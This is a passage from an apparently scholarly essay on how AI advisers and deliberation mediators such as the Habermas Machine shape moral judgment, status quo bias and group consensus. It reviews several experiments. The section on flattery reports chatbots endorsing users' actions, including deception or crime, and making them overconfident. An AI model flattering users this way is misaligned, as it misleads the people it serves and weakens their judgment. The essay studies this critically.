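Suppose that the users' gap *u* is 20 points and the weight *w* they give the AI's advice is 0.1. The eight main models that Lee and colleagues tested had an average gap of 24 points when they answered directly. Advice from a model with that gap would raise the users' gap only to 20.4. Gemma-3-12B, with a gap of 54, would raise it to 23.4, and a model with no bias toward inaction would lower it to 18. So an AI amplifies the bias only if its own bias is larger than the user's, and the effect is small when people give the advice little weight.

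The formula assumes that people follow all advice equally. If they follow advice to hold back more readily than advice to act, as they may have done in Wolff's first study, a perfectly balanced adviser could still make them less inclined to act. *w* can also be much larger than 0.1, as it was in a trial in Britain and the United States.

### The Behavioural Insights Team trial

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a British government unit, tested whether an AI makes people less biased. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results for 3,793 adults in four groups. The first group had no AI. The second could click to consult Pip, a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. The fourth had the same requirement, but BIT had instructed its version of Pip to ask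 questions, such as what the person was assuming or how the problem would look from the opposite perspective, instead of giving answers. Some philosophers have recommended Socratic AI advisers like this because they leave the thinking to the user.

The trial covered four familiar biases, each measured by the gap between two versions of a question.

- **Sunk costs.** A volunteer has booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and the local library then offers a better one for free. The volunteer has paid either the full $300 or a $30 deposit, neither of them refundable.
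- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver takes the route that makes fewer drivers late (11% against 15%). The passenger either catches the flight or misses it, and the driver must choose a route for the next trip.
- **Anchoring.** People guess how many babies are born each day in the United States after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000. The right answer is about 9,900.
- **The decoy effect.** People choose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a dearer one that includes the print edition. Half of them also see a print-only subscription at the dearer price, which makes the combined offer look like a bargain.

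The table shows the size of each gap, in percentage points except for anchoring. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI.

| Gap | No AI | Pip on request | Pip's advice | Pip's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the hotel, by money spent | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Choosing the worse route, by last result | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Median guess of births, by random number | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
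| Choosing the cheap subscription, by decoy | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |

Pip's advice greatly reduced three of the biases. If Pip was free of them, the formula above gives a *w* of about 0.45 for the hotel question and 0.7 for the taxi question. People apparently give an AI far more weight when it can show them that one option is better. For the births question, Pip could simply supply a good estimate, so that result is weak evidence of how people reason.

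The decoy question is the trial's best evidence on the effect of a biased adviser. When there were only two subscriptions, Pip sometimes warned that the more expensive one was there to make the other look cheap, which steered people to the cheaper one. When the decoy was present, Pip correctly identified it but still recommended the combined offer, based on the same comparison the decoy was meant to prompt. Its advice changed with an irrelevant feature of the question, and the gap among its users tripled. A model whose moral advice depends on the default could affect people in the same way.

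To check whether people had learned anything, BIT took Pip away at the end and asked two similar questions, one about gym classes and one about a cinema ticket for a film with terrible reviews. The groups did not differ in either bias. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that an AI will make them a better moral thinker, though a few minutes with a chatbot is very little practice.

### Trolley cases and the people who dropped out

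Participants in the BIT trial also judged two trolley cases. Denise can switch a train to a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Frank can save five people only by shoving a large man off a bridge into the train's path. Without AI, 85% approved of switching the train and about 14% approved of shoving the man. Among people who answered Pip's questions, about 83% approved of switching and 27% approved of shoving, so the gap was 56 points instead of 71. Pip's direct advice made no significant difference.

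BIT reports this effect for participants who saw Denise's case first, and suggests that the questions made them notice the similarity between the two cases. But the regression behind the figures uses one answer per person and compares people by which case came first. If these were first answers, nobody had yet seen the other case, so the questions must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people think longer about the five deaths.

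Consistency between the cases isn't necessarily an improvement either. Many philosophers, especially followers of Kant, think that shoving the man is worse because it uses him as a tool. Still, the questions moved some people toward an action that most participants condemned, so reflection with an AI can apparently lead people away from common opinion. We don't know whether it also weakened their attachment to the default. Testing that would require a second version of Frank's case, in which the man is already falling into the train's path and Frank can catch him.

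Uneven dropout makes all these comparisons less reliable. Of the participants who started, 94% of those in the group without AI finished, compared with 83% in the group that could consult Pip on request, 70% in the group with Pip's advice and 65% in the group with Pip's questions. The people who stayed were younger on average, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income. They probably also differed in ways that BIT did not measure, such as patience.

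Compared with the group without AI, the group with Pip's questions lost about 31% of the people who would otherwise have finished. Suppose everyone lost from Denise's case would have approved of switching the train, and everyone lost from Frank's case would have condemned the shove. Dropout alone would then lower approval of switching to 78% and raise approval of shoving to 20%. The gap would be 58 points, almost as narrow as the 56 that BIT observed. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, but in BIT's own worst-case estimates, some of the effects also shrink substantially or even reverse. The large reductions from Pip's advice are probably real, though the trolley result is much less certain.

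Extra time is another possible explanation. The median participant took about ten minutes with Pip's questions and six without AI. A group that had to think for four more minutes without a chatbot would have shown whether the questions had an effect beyond the added time.

### What chatbots do to people's status quo bias

Status quo bias is not one of BIT's four biases, but the hotel question comes close to testing it. In the version with the $30 deposit, keeping the booking meant paying another $270 for a worse room, yet 23% of people without AI kept it. The share was about 16% with Pip's advice and 30% with Pip's questions. The questions may therefore have strengthened people's attachment to an existing booking, even though they seemed to make people more open-minded about the trolley cases. The increase was statistically significant, but the dropout problem applies here too, and some participants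 may have had other reasons for preferring a hotel. A proper test would need a version in which the library is already booked and the hotel is the better offer.

The taxi question shows why one shouldn't simply count how often an AI recommends change. The better route was the one the driver had already taken, and Pip reduced a bias by making people less likely to abandon it after one unlucky trip. In the hotel question, Pip also reduced a bias, but by making people more likely to abandon an existing plan.

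*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) measured status quo bias itself in 1,100 people, most of them in Britain. A chatbot based on GPT-4o mini presented participants with one of three problems from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, either without a status quo or with one option as the status quo. The bias was strong in a budget problem and moderate in a problem about academic jobs, where the participant works at one college and has an offer from another. It did not appear in an investment problem.

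They express the effects as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages. In the budget problem, *h* was about 0.78, as in the original study, equivalent to a rise from 31% to 69%. In the jobs problem, it was 0.46 after a simple conversation and 0.58 after a demanding one, well below the original 1.26. Simple and demanding conversations did not differ significantly in any of the three problems, although the bias had appeared stronger after demanding conversations in their earlier, smaller experiment.

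The chatbot in this experiment gave no advice. It asked some questions about an unrelated subject, such as music, and then set out the options. The experiment therefore shows that people bring their status quo bias into a conversation with an AI, and that the conversation alone doesn't remove it. Combining this design with BIT's would answer the more important question of whether reflecting with an AI reduces or amplifies the bias. Participants would decide alone, consult an ordinary chatbot or talk to a friend. Within each group, some would see the status quo label on one option and the rest would see it on the other.

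### Assistants that argue for one moral theory

Short advice shifted Wolff's participants only slightly. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* that longer discussions can have a larger effect. They built two assistants from GPT-4o, one that always reasoned from moral rules and one that always reasoned from consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the assistants, exchanging about 50 messages in all, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas again without help.

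In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other ten, a similar act would not, so both theories condemn it. Comparing the two sets gives separate scores for each person's attachment to outcomes and to rules. Let *R* be the share of harmful acts the person rejects in the first set, and *S* the share they reject in the second. The outcome score is *U* = *S* − *R*, and the rule score is *D* = *R* / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects 60% of the acts in the first set and 90% in the second has *U* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If someone accepts every act in the first set and rejects every act in the second, *U* is 1 and *D* is undefined, so Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people across their two studies.

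The table shows the average scores after standardisation.

| Score and assistant | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule score, rule-based assistant | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule score, outcome-based assistant | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome score, outcome-based assistant | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Outcome score, rule-based assistant | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their rule scores and 0.98 in their outcome scores. These differences are large, since a gap of 0.9 means the average person in one group scores higher than about 82% of the other group. After two weeks, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Unlike in Wolff's first study, the argument from outcomes was at least as persuasive as the argument from rules, perhaps because the assistant could answer people's objections.

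Lyu and colleagues think participants had taken the arguments to heart. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered the answers they gave after talking to the assistant. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether their moral outlook had changed.

The second study tested for effects on political views. After discussing the dilemmas with an assistant or judging them alone, 274 Americans rated 11 policies they were asked to imagine their local government might introduce, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the rule-based assistant would make people oppose new policies in general. They reasoned that people who think in terms of rules worry more about doing wrong than about allowing it, and that supporting a new policy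 feels like an act while keeping the old one does not. They link this to omission bias and status quo bias.

As predicted, the assistant's effect on people's rule scores lowered their intention to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. The outcome-based assistant had no such effect on any policy. Ordinary partisanship cannot easily explain a drop in support for all the policies, because they included favourites of both the left and the right.

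These effects are indirect, however, and depend on two links. The first is the experimental finding that the rule-based assistant raised people's rule scores by about 0.63 compared with the control group. The second is a correlation between rule scores and opinions about the policies. For abortion rights, the estimated indirect effect was −0.52 on a seven-point scale, which implies that each additional point on the rule score went with about 0.8 points less support. Rule scores were not randomly assigned, so religion or general caution could account for part of that correlation.

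Besides being new, most of the policies either permit something that many people think wrong, such as killing or torture, or force people to do something, such as give up their organs after death. Someone who had come to care more about moral rules might reject them for that reason, even if they were already law. Paired framing would help distinguish this from status quo bias. Half of the participants would consider introducing the death penalty, and the other half would consider abolishing it where it already exists. If the rule-based assistant made people oppose both changes, it would have strengthened status quo bias. If it made them oppose introducing the death penalty and support abolishing it, it would have made them more averse to executions.

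The finding still matters for prevailing norms, because an assistant can argue for conventional morality just as persistently as for a philosophical theory. Anthropic's default toward conventional behaviour and OpenAI's reluctance to take sides are much milder than the instructions in these experiments, but people talk to ordinary chatbots for years rather than one afternoon. If a popular assistant consistently reasoned from the norms of its time, users who doubted those norms would probably move toward them, and other users would probably have fewer doubts. An assistant that argued for an unpopular view could weaken the same norms. The experiments show that either is possible, and which happens would depend largely on the principles the developer chooses.

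### Flattery and moral certainty

A common complaint about chatbots is that they agree with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when those actions involved deception or crime. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a flattering AI left participants more convinced that they had been right in a personal conflict and less willing to take responsibility for it.

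The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that a flattering AI reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict by 28% in an imagined chat and by 10% in a live one, compared with a less flattering AI. The flattering AI's replies were also less likely to mention the other person or their perspective. This matters for moral reflection because considering the other side's view is one of the main ways people revise a judgment. Even so, participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

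Opinions on public questions show a similar effect. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people talk briefly with chatbots about politically divisive subjects, which included gun control and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The main cause was a one-sided choice of facts. Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so people may avoid the kind of AI that would make them reconsider.

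*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how even a careful reasoner could become overconfident. Suppose a user is 50% confident in a view and thinks each supporting example is twice as likely to turn up if the view is true than if it is false. Three such examples should raise the user's confidence to 89%, since each one doubles the odds. But if the chatbot picks examples because they fit the user's view, they would have turned up whether or not the view was true, and confidence should stay at 50%. In an experiment where people had to discover a hidden rule, even GPT with its default behaviour raised their confidence by 5.4 points on average. The task did not involve morality, but the same thing could happen to someone who asks a chatbot for historical cases that support a moral opinion.

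Flattery preserves the user's existing view, which may or may not be the prevailing norm. In a society where 80% of people accept a practice and 20% condemn it, a chatbot that agrees with everybody would make both groups more certain. Since moral change requires some of the 80% to change their minds, flattery would probably slow it. But it could also encourage dissenters who would otherwise have given up, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

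These experiments also differ in what they compare flattering AI with. A "less flattering" AI may be neutral or may push back, and these could affect users differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better design. It compares a flattering AI, defined as one that actively affirms the user's views, with a neutral AI that presents several perspectives, and two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. Adding moral questions to that design would show whether an AI has to argue with people to make them hold their views less firmly, or only has to stop agreeing with them. The *Science* study covered only brief chats, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* points out, so the effects of months of agreement are still uncertain.

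### How far an AI can move opinion

An AI can change opinions when researchers direct it to argue for a point. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The drop had not changed significantly two months later. Landes and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Bai and colleagues, in which AI arguments increased support for bans on smoking and on assault weapons. An AI could probably also persuade some people to abandon a conventional moral opinion or return to one.

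A hidden slant might influence people less than open argument. Suppose a chatbot covertly argued against its users' opinion on some policy whenever the subject came up, and their opinions had hardly changed after two months. That would be somewhat reassuring about the biases in the previous sections, because a model's lean toward inaction or common opinion is also hidden from users.

It would not settle the matter, though. Users who ask directly whether to report a colleague or care for a difficult parent get a recommendation, and the experiments by Landes and colleagues show that people often defer to such recommendations. The imagined chatbot also argues against its users' beliefs, whereas one that favours prevailing norms agrees with most users. It could reinforce status quo bias just by making those users less likely to change their minds later.

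Testing whether a chatbot strengthens the hold of an existing norm would require a subject on which opinion might otherwise change, such as the treatment of farm animals. One group could use a chatbot that quietly defended current farming whenever food came up, a second could use one that quietly criticised it, and a third could use a neutral one. After two months, everyone would read the same strong argument for change. If the first group responded to it less than the neutral group, the chatbot would have strengthened the norm's hold, even if a survey just before the argument had found no difference between the two groups.

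## Experiments with AI mediators in group deliberation

The experiments in the previous section paired one person with one chatbot. Changing a law or custom takes many people, who have to find a position that enough of them can accept. An AI mediator is meant to help by drafting statements for them to endorse. It could weaken the influence of prevailing norms by showing a dissenter's argument to people who would never have met the dissenter. It could also reinforce those norms, because the statement that most members will endorse is likely to resemble what most of them already think.

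### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, credit him with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In their main experiments, groups of about five people spent some 15 minutes on each question without ever talking to one another:

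1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, 65 words on average, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine runs this simulated election several times, so that it has several winners to show.
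5. The group members rank the winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine then drafts a revised set from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members vote again.
7. Finally, they say whether they prefer the first statement or the revised one.

Present opinion influences the deliberation before participants write anything, through the choice of questions. To find potentially divisive issues in British public policy, the DeepMind team wrote 175 sample questions, had a language model produce 10,000 more, and removed those that might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this method cannot pick out an established consensus as something to debate. An issue is divisive only if people already disagree about it. In a society where almost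 nobody questioned slavery, the same procedure would probably not have listed it. Palomo Hernández grants that a group could choose its own questions, so the problem is in how the team used the machine and could be fixed without redesigning it.

The opinions in step 1 are what people think after five minutes, without briefing papers or expert witnesses. The models also learned from earlier opinions, because the team trained the writing model on statements that previous British participants had rated highly and the predicting model on how those participants had ranked statements.

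Step 3 may matter most for moral change. The machine first predicts votes from what people wrote before they had seen anyone else's view, so it treats a person who would have found a new argument convincing as unconvinced. A statement built on that argument can lose the simulated election before anybody reads it. People can express a change of mind only when they rank the finalists and write critiques, after the machine has discarded most of its candidate statements.

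### Agreement within groups

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and would earn a generous bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. However, the mediators were amateurs and nobody wrote critiques in this experiment, so the result is little evidence about professional mediation.

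When participants did write critiques, they preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. People might simply prefer whichever statement comes later, so in another experiment the machine wrote some second-round statements without the critiques. Participants ranked these lower than statements that used the critiques.

To measure division, the team asked everyone before and after whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Each group's score was the difference between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so an 80% to 20% split scores 60 points and an even split scores zero. In three sets of groups that used the machine, the average score rose by 6 to 9 points. In the first set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

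In another 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions instead, and their agreement did not change. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that the effect comes from mediation, whether by a person or an AI. If so, the AI's main advantage is speed, since it writes in seconds what takes a person several minutes.

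### What happened to minorities

Accounts of the study differ on whether minorities gained or lost. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the machine gave minority views more than their share of weight after people had written critiques. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, also mentions the critiques but stresses that opinion was more likely to move toward the majority. (Sharoff describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but only 200 of them formed one.) The original paper supports both accounts because it analysed the content of the statements and the opinions of the participants separately.

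To analyze the statements, the team used software that converts each text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line between the list for "No, I disagree" and the list for "Yes, I agree", and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions would best reproduce the position of the group's statement. A minority weight of 0.29 means that the statement sits 29% of the way from the majority's opinions to the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

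This is a real gain, but the measure shows only how far a statement leans to one side. A statement can move toward the minority just by sounding less certain, even if it includes none of the minority's reasons or proposals. The 155 outside raters who compared the machine's statements with the human mediators' found that the machine's captured the majority's perspective better, but they saw no difference in whether the two included the minority's view.

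The team tracked people's own opinions by comparing their ratings before and after deliberation. Members disagreed at the start of about 77% of the rounds. The side that began as the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The pull toward the majority is probably stronger than it appears from these figures. If everyone were equally likely to switch sides, majorities would tend to shrink because they have more members to lose. In a group split three to two, for example, the majority would on average lose three members for every two it gained.

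The AI mediator's own bias does not seem to explain the shift, because groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move toward the majority more than other groups did. Knowing the others' opinions is not a good explanation either, since some groups read those opinions without converging. People may have found the majority's case more persuasive when it was well written. Or a statement written in the voice of the whole group may exert more social pressure than four separate opinions. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations, and only social pressure would be a reason for concern.

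If groups of five form at random, the majority view in a group will usually match the prevailing norm. A view that 30% of the public holds will have a majority in about 16% of such groups. A view that 10% holds will have a majority in fewer than 1% of groups, and in 59% of groups nobody will hold it. A consistent shift toward the group's majority is therefore, on average, a shift toward what most of the country already thinks. A mediator that faithfully combines the opinions of five people also can't include an objection that none of them has thought of.

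### Which way opinion moved in the citizens' assembly

The 200 representative participants took part in an online citizens' assembly with three weekly sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether opinion moved in the same direction across groups. They found evidence that it did on five of the nine. The comparison with government policy in the last column is not part of their study.

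| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Compared with policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Toward change |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% | Toward change |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Toward change, though the wage already rose every year |
| Reach net-zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% | Toward a target already in law |
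| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | No clear policy either way |

Opinion on Brexit did not move. Opposition to free childcare for all from birth rose from 33% to 41%, a shift that favours existing policy, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Opinions on the retirement age and the value of the internet did not clearly move in a common direction.

Opinion did not drift consistently toward existing policy, and the clearest shifts, on prisons and asylum, were toward change. On both asylum and national pride, support for one position rose from under half to over half. Small groups tend to move toward their majority's view, but this evidently doesn't prevent the opinion of a whole assembly from changing, partly because people who start out neutral can go either way.

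It is unclear whether the AI mediator caused these shifts, because no part of the assembly discussed the questions without it. An hour of thinking about the questions might have had the same effect. The evidence of a shift on the minimum wage, net zero and national pride was marginal. All five shifts were toward agreeing with the position as the researchers had worded it. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between this movement and statements that leaned toward "agree". But the same pattern would appear if participants became more willing to agree with a sentence the second time they read it. Giving half of the participants the opposite wording would have ruled that out.

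Views on a single real policy can't reveal status quo bias, because a preference for fewer prisoners, for example, could rest entirely on the merits. To measure the bias, researchers could invent a city that is deciding whether its police may use facial recognition. Half of the groups would read that the city already allows it, and the other half that the city already bans it. If the gap in support for facial recognition between the two halves shrank after AI mediation, but not in groups that only thought or talked, the mediator would have reduced the bias.

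### How a voting rule can drop a reform

The Habermas Machine holds two elections, one with predicted votes and one with real ones, using the Schulze method. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this may be the wrong rule. If one option beats every other head to head, the Schulze method elects it. An option that is the shared favourite of a slim majority therefore always wins, however much everyone else dislikes it.

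Suppose ten villagers are discussing the greased-pig chase at their summer fair. Six enjoy it and four think it is cruel. The machine offers four statements:

- **A.** We should keep the chase.
- **B.** We should keep the chase this year, but some of us find it cruel, and the village should vote in the spring on replacing it.
- **C.** We should try a race without animals for one year.
- **D.** We should end the chase for good.

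The six rank them A, B, C, D and the four rank them D, C, B, A. Statement A wins, beating each of the others by six votes to four. It leaves out the proposed spring vote and any mention of cruelty, although B was nobody's last choice and the six ranked it second.

Chooi and colleagues instead recommend the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. It gives every possible group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with a share *t* of the voters can block a statement when all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − *t* of the available statements to it.

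The four critics are 40% of the village, so to block a statement they must all prefer more than 60% of the four statements to it, which means at least three. They all prefer B, C and D to A, so they can block A. The other six villagers need more than 40%, which means at least two statements. They all prefer A and B to C, and A, B and C to D, so they can block both C and D. B is the only statement that nobody can block.

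A language model can write endless statements, so Chooi and colleagues use probabilities instead of counts. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a set of alternatives that the model would produce with a total probability above 1 − *t* + ε. A larger ε makes blocking harder. The smallest ε at which no group can block a statement measures how far the statement is from being common ground. If the model is equally likely to write each of the four statements, the village's figures are as follows.

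| Statement | Head-to-head results | Who can block it | Smallest ε that saves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the chase | Beats B, C and D | The four | 0.15 |
| B: keep it for now, then vote | Loses to A | Nobody | 0 |
| C: one year without animals | Loses to A and B | The six | 0.10 |
| D: end the chase | Loses to A, B and C | The six | 0.35 |

By this standard the winner under the majority rule is worse common ground than C, which lost to it.

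A fairly simple procedure can find an acceptable statement. The model writes a batch of statements, and voters drawn at random, one after another, delete the one they like least until only one is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that this very probably works if the batch is large enough, and that the necessary size grows roughly with 1/ε² but doesn't depend on the number of voters. They then tested several rules on preferences ChatGPT made up for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that were far from common ground. A language model that wrote its own compromise usually did well, though less so when the researchers had not fitted it to the population. These results have not yet been tested with real groups.

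The veto would have protected the critics of the chase from the option they liked least, but it would not have given them what they wanted, and the pig would still run this summer. The rule is also neutral between reform and tradition. If six villagers wanted to end the chase and four wanted to keep it, the four could block D in the same way. The veto would weaken the status quo only where the people who want change are a minority, as they usually are early in a moral reform.

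Very small minorities get little from it. To block a statement, one villager in a group of ten would have to prefer more than 90% of the statements to that one, which is impossible when there are only four. With 100 statements, that villager could block nine.

The result also depends on what the model writes. If 98 of 100 statements keep the chase in some form, the four critics can block only the 39 they like least, and the village will certainly end up with a statement that keeps it. Chooi and colleagues say that the model's range of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. The tests of models in earlier sections show why this is difficult. A model that leans toward inaction or common opinion may rarely write the reform proposal, and a voting rule can choose only from the statements the model writes.

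Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) agree that the machine's rule for weighing members' views can be changed, and say it could be used deliberately to amplify minorities. An earlier version of the system tried out rules that ranged from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. But they also propose scaling up in a way that could make the problem worse. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then look for agreement among tables and among clusters of tables. A reform with 10% support would have about one supporter at each table. If a majority rule decided what each table passed on, the reform could be dropped at the first stage, even though 100 residents wanted it.

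### Objections to aiming at consensus

Some critics think AI mediators should not be searching for agreement, even under a better voting rule. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the central point as a conflict between optimising for consensus and deliberating as an exercise of autonomy. People who reach agreement by answering one another's reasons have produced it themselves, but if a system searches many drafts for the wording they are most likely to approve, the same level of approval may reflect how well the system searched.

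Palomo Hernández develops the objection from Habermas's own writings. On this reading, Habermas thinks people in a discussion must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their will, but he doesn't treat agreement as the goal and even calls consensus unattainable. Discovering that two positions are irreconcilable can be a good outcome. The machine can't produce that outcome, because every round ends with a winning statement. Palomo Hernández adds that participants never get to defend a view or question another person's, and that the machine treats their preferences as given when it should help them work out what to prefer. This last criticism is accurate about how the machine selects statements but less accurate about its effects, since in 30% of rounds participants reported that their own view had moved closer to the group's.

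Tessler, Evans and colleagues first presented their paper in April 2025. It doesn't mention Volpe, but it contains a reply to this kind of objection. They borrow their idea of common ground from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A common-ground statement could therefore read "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". People might also accept a result as legitimate because the procedure was fair, while still disagreeing with it. The machine's statements are only proposals, which the group can criticise, change or reject.

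This answers the claim that an AI mediator must hide disagreement, but it doesn't show that the existing machine avoids hiding it. The team trained the machine to write statements that people approve of, and in the 2024 experiments it wrote mostly in the form "We believe". A frank description of a disagreement will win over a vaguer statement that everybody can sign only if participants prefer it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that in very large groups, seeking endorsement could lead to short, bland statements.

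When a group fails to agree, the present arrangement usually continues, and this matters a great deal for status quo bias. If only change requires consensus, a small number of opponents can stop any reform, which gives the status quo an advantage unrelated to its merits. The law on hitting pupils in the first section shows that this advantage comes from the default, because if the law expires at the end of the year, its supporters are the ones who need an agreement. A mediator that increases agreement could make change easier when change requires consensus, and Tessler and colleagues present common ground as a step toward collective action. But if the mediator gets agreement by leaving out whatever is controversial, it will leave out most reforms, because a proposal to change a widely accepted practice is nearly always controversial.

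The effect would be greater if people mistook the machine's statement for a neutral finding. In a letter to *Science* (2025), Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood the choices behind it, such as the ranking method. In the pig-chase example, a villager who reads statement A as "what the village thinks" will not know that a different rule would have produced B. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud recommend using such systems as compasses that help a group find possible directions, and warn against letting them make binding decisions.

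### Designs with other aims

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) contrasts systems that look for common ground, tools that try to make opinions less extreme, and advisers that try to improve an individual's moral reasoning. A tool that rewards moderate opinions would be a poor choice for moral reform, since opponents of an accepted practice generally start at one end of the range of opinion.

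Polis, an online platform that predates modern chatbots, shows a group where its members disagree. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The platform then sorts people into clusters by how they voted and highlights statements that get support in every cluster. *Habermolt* (2026), which is mainly about AI delegates that deliberate on people's behalf, says that Polis maps a disagreement, whereas the Habermas Machine distils a single statement.

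One way to find statements with support across clusters is to multiply each statement's approval rates in the clusters. Suppose Polis has found one cluster with 80% of participants and another with 20%.

| Statement | Large cluster approves | Small cluster approves | Overall approval | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's favourite | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| A shared concern | 60% | 70% | 62% | 0.42 |
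| The minority's reform | 5% | 95% | 23% | 0.05 |

A simple vote would choose the majority's favourite. Multiplying support across the clusters puts the shared concern well ahead, so the large cluster can't win by numbers alone. But the minority's reform comes last under both methods. Searching for statements that bridge divisions protects a minority but doesn't promote the view that sets it apart.

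Polis has two other features that could help a dissenter. Anyone can submit a statement in their own words, and people in every cluster can then vote on it. In random groups of five, most people would never meet a view that 10% of the public holds. On Polis they could, and everybody would see if it appealed to people outside that 10%. The map also shows that a whole cluster supports the minority's reform, even though the reform does not count as common ground. But the dissenters must be numerous enough, and vote similarly enough, to form a cluster. Chooi and colleagues point out that the proportional veto protects every possible group of voters, even if no one has identified it in advance.

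Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis to decide how a chatbot should behave. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and the researchers trained a model on a set that had broad support across the opinion groups. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed equally well in language and mathematics. Letting the public choose the principles is a reasonable answer to the complaint that developers choose everyone's moral adviser, but it offers less to someone with an unusual moral view. A principle that divided the public was unlikely to be included, and the resulting model applies the widely supported principles for everyone who uses it. If many developers did this, models could repeat one year's norms back to the people who already hold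 them, which might reduce moral diversity in the long run.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. A language model interviewed each person about the considerations behind their answer and wrote these up as a short description of a value. Other participants then looked at pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. Each judgment is drawn as an arrow from the first value to the second, and together the arrows form a "moral graph". The values with the most arrows pointing to them count as the wisest for that situation.

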